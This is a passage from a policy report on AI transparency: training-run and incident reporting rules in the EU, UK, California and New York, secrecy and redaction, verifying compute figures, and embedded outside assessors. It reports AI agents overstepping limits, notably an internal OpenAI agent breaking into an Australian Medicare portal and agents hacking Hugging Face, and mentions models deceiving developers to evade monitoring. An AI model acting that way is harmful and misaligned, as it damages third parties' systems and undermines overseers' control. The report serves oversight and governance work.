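| Training data | Detailed description, including biases | Sources, amounts and selection | General description | No |
| Training compute | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | No |
| Training time | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | No |
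| Energy for training | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | No |
| Compute to run the model | Expected requirements | Benchmark figure | Not listed | No |
| Dangerous-capability results | Yes, before and after safeguards | No | Yes | Summary, from large developers |
| Outside evaluators | Expertise, independence, time and access | No | Their reports, if available | Extent of their role, from large developers |
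| Why the risk is acceptable | Not listed | No | Yes | No |
| Who receives it | Government in full, the public in part | Officials on request; some fields go to companies building on the model | AI Office; a public summary where needed | The public |

Only the EU documentation form has fields for training compute, training time and energy. For the example run, including post-training, the developer would enter 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 120 days (or three million chip-days) and about 100,000 megawatt-hours. It would give these figures to officials who asked for them, but none of these rules would require it to publish them or share them with its customers.

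The UK list includes the maximum planned compute before training, but does not explicitly include the final amount at release. Officials who followed it exactly would know that the example developer had planned for up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but might never learn that it used 1.04 × 10²⁶. The phrase "training details" in the release list could cover the final figure, but a developer could easily read it more narrowly.

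The UK list is stronger on safety tests because it includes the model's capabilities both before and after safeguards. Suppose the example model solves 45% of the hacking tasks without safeguards and 3% with them, because it then refuses most of the tasks. The 3% describes what an ordinary customer can do. Reporting only that figure would be accurate but misleading, because the 45% is a better guide to what someone could do after stealing the weights or finding a way round the safeguards.

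The developer also has to state in the EU model report the conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. For example, it might argue that the model is safe because its filters stop 95% of dangerous requests. If an outside group later got half of such requests through, it would be clear from the report that this reasoning no longer held.

California's report is the shortest of the four and the only one meant entirely for the public. All frontier developers must give the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and basic facts such as the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls these basic facts "technical specifications". Only large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that a company can comply by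 including the information in a system card or model card, which most leading developers already publish.

How much a large developer must say about risk depends on its own safety framework, because the law requires summaries of the assessments the developer commits to there. In September 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A developer that had promised less would have had less to publish, so rules of this kind can penalise a company for ambitious promises unless the state also sets a minimum.

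### Updates when a model changes

Developers keep changing models after release. They may train them further, connect them to new tools or loosen their safeguards. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new transparency report before it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law doesn't specify how much modification counts as substantial.

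Compute would be a poor way to decide. Suppose the developer of the example run uses another 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning after release, which adds less than a tenth to the total. That could still raise the model's hacking score from 45% to 62%, which is past the developer's own danger threshold. A much larger amount of training to improve the model's grammar in 40 languages might not affect its risks.

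A rule about modified models also may not clearly cover new tools, because a developer can give a model a web browser without altering its weights. The UK government suggested a new risk assessment when a model gains access to tools or plugins, as well as after fine-tuning. The EU code goes further and requires an updated model report whenever the developer has reason to think that its justification for accepting the risk is no longer sound. The reason could be a change to the model, a serious incident or new research by outsiders. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model and its risks haven't changed.

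The EU's rule is the most useful of these because it covers changes in the world as well as in the model. The rule depends on the developer noticing that its argument has failed, but the six-month update limits how long the developer can go without checking.

### Incident reports

An incident report is due when something goes wrong, whatever stage the model has reached. The UK government suggested reporting any security breach at the company, and any case in which an AI system, "deployed or not", causes substantial harm or comes close to it. The report could say:

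- what happened, where, and when it started and ended
- who was affected and how badly
- which models were involved
- who was responsible for dealing with it
- how the company could have avoided it

California's definition is narrower. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, and harm from a catastrophic risk only once the harm has happened. The California Assembly analysis explains that legislators had limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Google's small training run probably wouldn't qualify, because a model that stops mentioning shortcuts in a small experiment doesn't materially increase that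 risk.

The law's limits became controversial when California decided that the OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face was below the reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought Governor Newsom should have accepted the stronger original bill, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law.

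Including near-misses would catch more of these cases but could produce too many reports. If a company ran a billion agent tasks and one in a million came close to causing harm, it would have 1,000 near-misses to report. A government could ask for a separate report on each case in which an agent reached or attacked someone else's computers, and for a quarterly count of the rest.

The deadlines vary widely. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours. Under the EU code, the time depends on the harm:

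- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The EU periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The first report can be incomplete, because the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This makes a short deadline practical, since a company can usually describe what happened within five days, even if it needs two months to find the cause.

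### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run its own instructions on the server behind a Medicare statistics portal, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

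OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August, after looking back through billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

The email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI discovered it. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the delay after discovery. The table shows when a report would have been due under each of these time limits if OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August.

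| Time limit | Latest date for a report | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days (EU code, critical infrastructure) | 14 August | 27 |
| 72 hours (New York) | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 17 August | 24 |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress) | 19 August | 22 |
| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 |

Those days matter because anyone else who discovered the flaw in the portal could have used it while it stayed open. Services Australia was working on repairs by 14 September. Under a five-day limit, it could have started more than three weeks earlier.

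These rules would probably not have helped Australia. Nobody was hurt, so the breach seems to fall outside California's definition, and New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's five-day limit fits a cyberattack better, but lawyers could dispute whether reading non-sensitive files was serious enough. More importantly, companies report under these rules to California, New York or Brussels. Australia would need its own law, or an agreement that other governments would pass on reports about harm to Australian systems. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

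A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't speed up discovery, which accounted for up to 54 of the 83 days. It may even reward a company for not looking, since the deadline never starts if nobody notices the breach. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security, quoted in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), thought the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government had taken to detect the breach, and recommended monitoring agents while they run. A government could require such monitoring for any internal agent with internet access. It could also ask about monitoring in the regular reports on internal deployment, so that officials would know about a weakness before an agent exploited it.

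The Australian government was slow as well. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". According to Information Age, staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger would achieve little if the warning then sat unread for a day and a half. A law that sets a deadline for companies should therefore also name an office to receive the reports and make sure someone there reads them at night and at weekends.

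## Who may see the report, and how secrets are protected

A training-run report can help only the people who receive it, but each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. The specimen report includes the state of the company's security, the date training will end and a forecast of how well the model can hack. A security agency, a competitor and a school could each use different parts of it.

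### What each recipient would get

In 2023 the UK government suggested giving complete information to central AI bodies, regulators and security agencies, and less to everyone else. It didn't specify who should receive each field, so the table applies its general advice to five fields.

| Field | Central AI bodies and regulators | Security agencies | Other developers | Independent assessors | Users | Public |
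|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | In full | In full | Not suggested | Case by case | Not suggested | Not suggested |
| Location | In full | In full | Not suggested | Case by case | Not suggested | Not suggested |
| Dataset | In full | In full | Not suggested | Case by case | Not suggested | General description |
| Dangerous-capability results | In full | In full | Highlights and lessons | Case by case | Unsafe and forbidden uses | Overview |
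| Security measures | In full | Directly from the developer | Good practice | Case by case | Precautions they should take | General summary at most |

Assessors might receive much of what the government gets, because they can't test a model properly without it. The UK list names only government authorities as recipients before and during training, so the public would first hear about the example model at its release in August 2027, more than five months after training began.

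The advice on public reports is also hard to follow. The government wanted developers to publish an overview of their capability tests but redact information that "exposes the capabilities or vulnerabilities of the model". A cautious lawyer could use that phrase to remove every test result. However, the government warned against rules so strict that they caused "excessive opacity", and suggested that an independent panel of experts could oversee these decisions.

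### Kolt and colleagues' framework

Kolt and colleagues propose that the subject of the information should determine who receives it. Details of how a company builds and uses its models, including current and upcoming training runs, would go only to government. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would go to government, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society, but not to the general public.

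Developers would send documents that many of them already produce, such as model cards, test results and incident records, over channels as secure as their own internal systems. Different agencies could receive different parts. A biosecurity agency, for example, would get the biological tests. The experts would also advise officials on what to ask for.

Only developers that contribute reports would receive any. This rule gives companies a reason to join, but a weaker one for a leading company with little to learn from the others. The rule could also keep safety lessons from the companies that need them most. If Google had told only such a group that it had accidentally penalized a model's reasoning, a careless developer outside the group could have made the same mistake.

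Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two kinds of information is hard to draw. A method for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more useful. Their cybersecurity list is more worrying. They reserve data-centre locations for government, but would give competitors and outside experts complete reports of break-ins and the results of penetration tests, which are trial attacks on a company's systems. The test results could guide a real intruder. Sending them only to security agencies seems much safer, and other developers could still learn the type of weakness once the company had fixed it.

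Kolt and colleagues give four reasons why developers might be reluctant to report, and suggest a remedy for each.

| Developer's worry | Proposed remedy | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors will learn its secrets | Send development details only to government, and some only to certain agencies | Safety information can reveal technical methods too |
| Bad news will damage its reputation | Remove its name from reports to other developers and experts | Readers may recognise the company from its tests |
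| Reports will expose it to lawsuits | A "safe harbour" that protects companies from liability for what they report | Requires legislation |
| Competitors won't take part | A joint commitment, backed by deposits that companies recover as they report | The deposit has to be large enough to matter |

Anonymity is especially weak in such a small industry. If there are five leading developers, each can rule itself out and has a one-in-four chance of guessing a report's source before reading it.

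Deposits would have to be large. If each company paid in $10 million and recovered $1 million with every quarterly report, a company that stopped reporting after a year would lose $6 million, which is very little compared with the hundreds of millions it costs to build a leading model.

### Grounds for withholding information

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to be open with the public about how they carried them out. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

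Under this wording, a company should publish unless it has a good reason not to. But it isn't clear whether an increase in risk must also be disproportionate, or whether any increase is reason enough. Almost every fact about a training run would help an attacker slightly, so a company that took the second reading could justify publishing almost nothing.

Belfield set out the benefits and drawbacks of publishing each entry in a report made before training, but mostly left others to weigh them. The table summarises these arguments, except those about location, which an earlier section described. The last column adds an invented public version for the example run.

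| Entry | Reason to withhold | Reason to publish | Possible public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dates | Competitors could change their plans to release first | Schools and job centres can prepare | "Training will end in mid-2027" |
| Compute | Suggests costs and performance | Helps people estimate capability and emissions | "Between 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP" |
| Training data | Reveals sources that competitors lack | Informs debates about copyright and biological risk | Main types of data; no biological sequences |
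| Expected capability | Suggests performance | People can prepare, and check the forecast later | "May pass our danger threshold for hacking" |
| Monitoring plan | Might reveal security weaknesses | Shows that the company is looking for surprises | How often it tests, and the score at which it will pause |
| Security measures | Would help attackers | Encourages other companies to match them | "An outside test confirmed that we meet our own standard" |
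| Evaluators | Very little | People can object to weak testing | Their names and the weeks they will have |

Publishing less precise figures can protect much of the commercially sensitive information. If a competitor learned that the example run would take 72 million chip-hours, and assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour, it could estimate the cost at $144 million. From the public range for compute, it could estimate only that the cost was probably between $140 million and $280 million, even if it guessed the type of chip and the utilisation correctly. The public would still know that the run was above 10²⁶ FLOP.

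Many commercial secrets also stop being sensitive over time. For example, once a model is on sale, competitors can no longer use the date its training ended to plan a rival launch, so the developer could publish the exact date then.

Some commercial harm shouldn't count as a reason for secrecy. Belfield mentions the allegation that describing training data more openly might reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. Losing such a case would cost a company money, but that is different from a competitor copying a dataset the company paid for. If the Seoul test protected companies from the legal consequences of their own conduct, those that had behaved worst would have the strongest claim to secrecy.

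Deciding whether to publish dangerous-capability results is harder because they can help both attackers and defenders. The UK government's compromise was to publish summary results but not the detailed techniques for getting a model to do dangerous things. Even a summary carries some risk. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that a forecast of how someone could misuse a model may give criminals a reason to steal it. A statement that the example model will probably solve 45% of hard hacking tasks might do that, but it would also warn hospitals and power companies to repair their systems. The case for publishing it is stronger if the developer has already secured the weights.

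Another reason the UK government gave for withholding details of how a developer made a model is that they might help others build a similar one. A compute figure would give a competitor little help. Results from small models reveal more, because they show how efficiently the developer's methods turn compute into lower loss. But OpenAI and Anthropic both published loss figures in late 2026, so leading companies evidently consider some disclosure of this kind acceptable.

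### Who decides what is secret

Under SB 53, the developer first decides what to redact. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) allows it to redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes much the same rule in New York.

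SB 53 doesn't require the developer to show the full version to an official who could check the redactions, so a company could remove something merely embarrassing, call it a trade secret, and face no questions unless the attorney general investigated. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) described trade secrecy claims as a challenge for enforcing the EU's AI Act.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, treat trade secrecy as a conditional limit on disclosure, where a public authority mediates between the company and those who want the information. They draw on a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court in a case about Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company. The court held that a company claiming trade secrecy had to give the disputed information to an authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests. This approach would suit training-run reports well,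 because the government would already have the full version. The developer could propose redactions, and an official could reject those that served only to avoid criticism.

### Handling reports inside government

Mulani and Whittlestone wanted only a small, trusted team to see unredacted reports. They also wanted officials and companies to agree on rules for passing information on, perhaps modelled on the Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity teams use to mark how widely they may share a warning:

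- red: only the named recipients
- amber: people who need it in the recipient's organisation or among its clients
- green: the wider professional community
- clear: anyone

In the example run, the data centre's address could be marked red, the hacking forecast amber, a lesson about filtering data green, and the public summary clear. Mulani and Whittlestone thought software could eventually enforce some of these rules. For example, a government portal could show the energy department the total power that all the reported runs would need, without revealing any individual report.

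A store of reports from every leading developer would be a tempting target, because one break-in could expose them all. Officials could reduce the damage by keeping the most sensitive entries elsewhere, which is another advantage of sending security details straight to security agencies.

The government could also publish combined or anonymous information, as the UK paper suggested. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of this kind on critical safety incidents. New York's new AI office must do so from January 2028.

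A combined total can reveal a company's plans if too few companies contribute to it. Suppose only two developers report planned runs in one quarter, and the government publishes a total of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer of the example run can subtract its own 1.04 × 10²⁶ and learn that its competitor plans to use 1.96 × 10²⁶. Officials could wait until they had figures from at least four companies, or publish a range.

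### Legal liability

A developer may worry that its report will become evidence against it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants suggested safe harbours for companies, evaluators and government bodies that disclose a risk before anyone has found a way to reduce it.

The protection shouldn't excuse a company that reports a risk and then ignores it. A narrow rule would stop people from using the report itself as evidence in a lawsuit, but let them prove the same facts from the company's other records. Someone harmed by the example model could still sue, and the developer would be no worse off for having reported.

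Forecasts need separate protection because honest ones can be wrong. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer of the example run might forecast a hacking score of 45% and then find that the model scores 70%. The developer would have a good defence if it had based the forecast on proper tests of smaller models, and a weaker one if it had ignored results that pointed to a higher score.

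### Freedom-of-information requests

Once a government holds a report, journalists and competitors may be able to request a copy. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law. The legislature reasoned that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

New York has a similar exemption, which also covers any report that the state's AI office sends to another government body, according to the text on the New York State Senate's website. SB 53 has no equivalent sentence, although California may pass incident reports to federal agencies, which have their own disclosure law.

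Britain has no freedom of information exemption specifically for AI reports. To withhold them, officials would have to rely on the general exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, such as those for national security and commercial interests. The commercial exemption applies only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so a department couldn't guarantee in advance that every entry in a report would stay private.

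That uncertainty might discourage voluntary reports, but the American exemptions protect too much. They cover whole documents, including harmless parts, and have no end date. A better rule might protect a report until the model's release and then require officials to justify each entry they still want to keep secret.

### Competition law

Companies that know their competitors' costs and launch dates can avoid competing without making an agreement. If five developers told one another when their next models would be ready, each could delay a price cut until just before a competitor's launch. Competition authorities are therefore suspicious of such private exchanges, even when the companies have a good reason for them.

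Belfield argues that sharing sensitive information with the public or with governments shouldn't raise competition concerns, whereas sharing it privately with a few competitors might. This is broadly right, but public statements can sometimes raise them too. In 2016, for example, the European Commission obtained commitments from container shipping companies after investigating whether their public announcements of price increases helped them to coordinate. A training date published for safety reasons is much less suspicious than a future price, but developers would be wise to leave prices out of their reports.

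Belfield suggests that companies exchange only necessary security information, or share it through a third party or the government. An official could remove dates, costs and product plans from a report and send competitors only the safety lesson. The UK government cautioned against giving some firms privileged access to information that would help them compete. This is a problem for Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors receive reports, since the rule would exclude newcomers with nothing to contribute yet.

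### Passing reports between governments

Thurnherr considered what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with an international network of similar bodies, and sorted the information into three groups:

| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an incident |
| Decide case by case | Capability forecasts, detailed test methods, test results after release |
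| Don't share with the whole network | Test results before release, secret details of models, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

Most of a first training-run report would belong in the bottom two rows, so other countries would get little early warning from it. Thurnherr suggests that institutes might still share some of the most sensitive material with individual allies.

The main reason for caution is that each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. If each institute had a 2% chance of leaking a document, and the risks were independent, sending it to ten institutes would raise the total risk to about 18%. A leak could help criminals or a rival state, and companies might then stop giving information to the institute that had passed it on. Thurnherr notes that losing companies' cooperation would matter less if institutes could compel them to share information.

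A government whose own systems are in danger has a stronger claim to information than other members of the network. Australia needed to know about the flaw in its Medicare portal, but not how OpenAI had trained the agent that found it. An institute could pass on such a warning immediately and leave out any details about the model that the affected government couldn't use.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act already allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Britain might be able to use this to receive notices of training runs without first requiring developers to report. But it would need such an agreement, and the Act refers to "regulatory authorities", which AISI is not.

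### The case for publication

Private reports can leave the public with no way to judge the company or the government. Suppose officials receive the example developer's forecast in secret and do nothing, and someone later uses the model to help shut down a power grid. Voters may never learn that the government had a warning. A future government could also stop collecting reports, as the US did when Trump revoked Biden's order, and outsiders would have no earlier published reports to consult.

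Secrecy is worse when companies also decide whether to tell officials anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which says only that the company will "aim to share" relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The reviewers scored this 50% because they found words such as "may" and "aim to" too vague. If a company broke such a promise, the public would probably not find out.

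Published documents let outsiders find problems that officials miss or ignore. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of omitting risk assessments in September 2026 because it could compare the company's public reports with its public framework. If both had been confidential, only OpenAI and the state could have compared them. Publication also makes promises harder to abandon. If the example developer announced that it would pause training at a hacking score of 50%, its employees would know that the public expected it to pause.

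However, a company may write less candidly for the public than for a regulator. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep some findings confidential, which can make developers less defensive and reviews more open. Even a company that invites scrutiny will want to withhold some evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of an outside assessment in November 2026.

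These arguments support a full private report with a shorter public version, as long as someone other than the developer reads both and confirms that the public version isn't misleading. If the example developer published only the model's 3% hacking score with safeguards, the official or panel that reviews redactions could require it to add the 45% score without them, or at least to say that the model is much more capable without its safeguards.

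## Checking whether a report is true

The EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures. When Ansari reviewed the three systems in April 2026, none had an independent technical way to check those figures. Officials can still check much of a report, and the first checks require only arithmetic.

### Comparing the figures with each other

A compute estimate based on the model should agree with one based on the hardware. A report that gives the parameters, tokens, chips and dates therefore implies a utilisation figure, even if the developer leaves it out.

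In the example run, the parameters and tokens imply 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is 40% of what the chips could do at full speed in the same time, which is within the usual range of 20% to 60%. The table shows what happens if one entry in the report changes and the rest stay the same.

| Entry in the report | Implied utilisation | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens, not 30 trillion | 13% | What else were the chips doing? |
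| 40 days of pre-training, not 83 | 83% | Did other chips take part? |
| 12,500 chips, not 25,000 | 80% | Was there a second site? |
| 800 billion parameters, not 400 billion | 80% | Does the model use all of them for each token? |

A very low figure deserves as much attention as a very high one. A figure of 13% may mean that the developer's software is inefficient, or that the cluster spent most of its time on a model that isn't in the report.

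Comparing a model's capability with what its reported compute predicts is a much less precise check. Doubling the compute would lower the forecast loss by only about 0.01 on the curve fitted to the developer's small models, and a better training method could easily lower it by as much. The developer's forecast range of 1.74 to 1.79 is consistent with anything from about a fifth of the reported compute to five times as much. Checking the loss could therefore reveal a gross error, but not that a developer had used twice the compute it reported.

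These comparisons are good at catching typing errors, confused units and careless lies, but they won't catch a developer that uses the same formulas to make false figures agree. To catch that, officials need a figure from someone other than the developer.

### A meter reading that doesn't fit

Electricity is one such figure. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the example run draws 35 megawatts and should use 70 gigawatt-hours in pre-training. If the site's meter showed 105 gigawatt-hours, officials should ask why. If the extra electricity had gone into the same model at the same efficiency, pre-training alone would have used 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the American states' threshold.

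There are several innocent explanations:

- The reading covers a longer period. With post-training, the example run lasts 120 days and uses about 101 gigawatt-hours.
- Other machines share the meter, such as another tenant's servers or chips that answer customers' questions.
- Each chip draws 2.1 kilowatts, perhaps because the cooling is inefficient.
- The developer abandoned part of the run and repeated it. The discarded work used electricity but doesn't count towards the model's compute.

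Hourly readings would narrow down these explanations. A steady 35 megawatts for 3,000 hours suggests a longer period, while 52.5 megawatts for 2,000 hours suggests either more machines or machines that each use more power. In the second case, officials could ask for a list of the hardware at the site, since 52.5 megawatts could power 37,500 of the example run's chips.

A reading of exactly 70 gigawatt-hours wouldn't prove the report true either. If the chips achieved 60% utilisation instead of 40% while drawing about the same power, they would again have done 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations. Power data alone also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes one for the other.

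### Evidence from other people

A compute provider's allocation logs record which chips a customer had and when, and its bills show what the customer paid for. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an audit of these records could work, though they were writing about export controls. The provider would calculate each customer's compute, check the hours against its bills, and report twice a year. For pre-training in the example run, the bills should show 50 million chip-hours.

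Provider records are probably the best evidence of a rented cluster's size, because a false report would have to match another company's accounts to go undetected. They don't show what the customer trained, and one provider's records don't cover chips that the customer owns or rents elsewhere.

Satellite images can show that a data centre exists, is growing, or has a new power plant. Infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared site. These images help officials find very large unreported clusters, but not a cluster as small as the example run's.

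Employees may know things that no meter records, such as that the company trained a second model or left a bad test result out of its report. But their knowledge may be incomplete or mistaken, so officials would still need logs or other witnesses. Employees who come forward also need legal protection. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

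Inspectors on site can count chips, compare serial numbers with the developer's inventory, and ask to see which jobs the machines have run. Checking a sample can be enough. If the site in the example had 37,500 chips and the developer had reported only 25,000, an inspector who picked ten at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one unreported chip.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of on-site inspections as high and that of provider audits as medium. As an example of how inspections can fail, they cite a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro, who allegedly staged an inspection with dummy servers after shipping the real ones to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the staff they meet and check that the equipment works. Inspections are also expensive, and each one shows only what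 is there that day.

### What hardware can measure

Ansari sorted 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use. Some have versions at more than one level of readiness. The table gives the main examples.

| Readiness | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Provider records, power monitoring, inspections, recognising training in co-operative data centres | Cutting off cloud access, export controls, reporting duties |
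| Needs engineering | Customer identity checks, chip registers, software that estimates a chip's location | Limits on cluster size, wider controls on chip-making |
| Needs research | Meters on chips that count operations, proof of training, secure hardware that vouches for a computation | Off-switches and licences built into chips |
| Speculative | Cryptographic approval of a run by several parties | Network limits built into chips |

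Most of the methods now available to governments give indirect evidence. A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would come much closer to settling a dispute over a compute figure. But Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters and another four years to deploy them widely, so they won't be available for a run that starts in 2027.

For a proof of training, the developer would save the weights at regular intervals during the run and record which data the model trained on in between. A checker would pick an interval at random, repeat that part of the training, and see whether the result matched the next saved weights. In the example run, repeating 1% of pre-training would occupy the whole cluster for 20 hours. Ansari describes a proposal to run this check on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, so that the developer wouldn't have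 to hand its data to a rival or a foreign government. A match would be strong evidence that the declared training took place. To rule out undeclared training, officials would also need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

### Recognising training from a chip's current

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two studies from 2026 that tried to detect training from outside the software. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current a chip drew and could distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip, using the chip's own sensor readings. Both teams used labelled examples to teach a program to recognise training. Detection fell sharply, in one case to 43%, against some kinds of concealment that weren't among the examples, although Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the loss with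 a second test.

Kimpson tried the opposite approach of teaching the program only what permitted work looks like. The operator declares everything the chip will do, and the program flags anything else, so it doesn't need examples of training, hidden or not.

Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared work was idling and inference, which means using a finished model to answer prompts. Other recordings contained undisguised training, training hidden in five ways, and computing unrelated to AI. The program learned from five-second windows of some of the declared recordings, and Kimpson used others to set the threshold for flagging a window as unusual. During continuous monitoring, the program raised an alarm if three out of five consecutive windows were unusual.

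The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training. On the day set aside for testing, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate is low for one chip but could be unmanageable for a cluster. At one alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 25,000 separate probes would raise about 2,800 false alarms an hour. The rate is also uncertain, because the chip was in use for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours.

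The method depends on the operator being honest during the initial recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the program was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip later idled, so anyone would have noticed the mistake. The greater danger is that an operator trains a model while the inspectors are recording its supposedly permitted work. The program can then learn to classify training as normal and raise no alarm when the operator trains a model later.

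Inspectors would therefore have to make sure that no training took place during the initial recording. They would also need to record on several days, because the program wrongly flagged 29% of the inference from other days when it relied on a recording from a single session. Kimpson recommends testing the program with known training from time to time, but found that it could pass such a test and still miss hidden training.

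An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared computing unrelated to AI almost always set off the alarm, so officials would have to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, more than 2,000 times smaller than the one in the example run. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator that adapted to it. If the method works on large clusters, it could help confirm that a company's inference cluster isn't also training an unreported model. It wouldn't show whether a developer gave the right compute figure for a run it reported.

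### Assessors inside the companies

Measurements of chips can't show whether a developer has described its risks fairly. To check that, someone has to read internal documents, question staff and look at unpublished results. In September 2026 leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, according to *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Apollo set out the case for such access on 29 September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It pointed out that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the hack of Hugging Face.

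According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR had less access than some employees would. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

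On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

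The agreements give assessors fairly similar rights to publish:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company redact a report? | Yes | Yes, if the information is confidential |
| Can it delay a report? | No general right announced | It can ask for a delay |
| What can assessors say about the limits on their work? | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research can explain its conditions and limitations |

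These terms are better than earlier ones. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's work for METR. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing, though it didn't redact anything.

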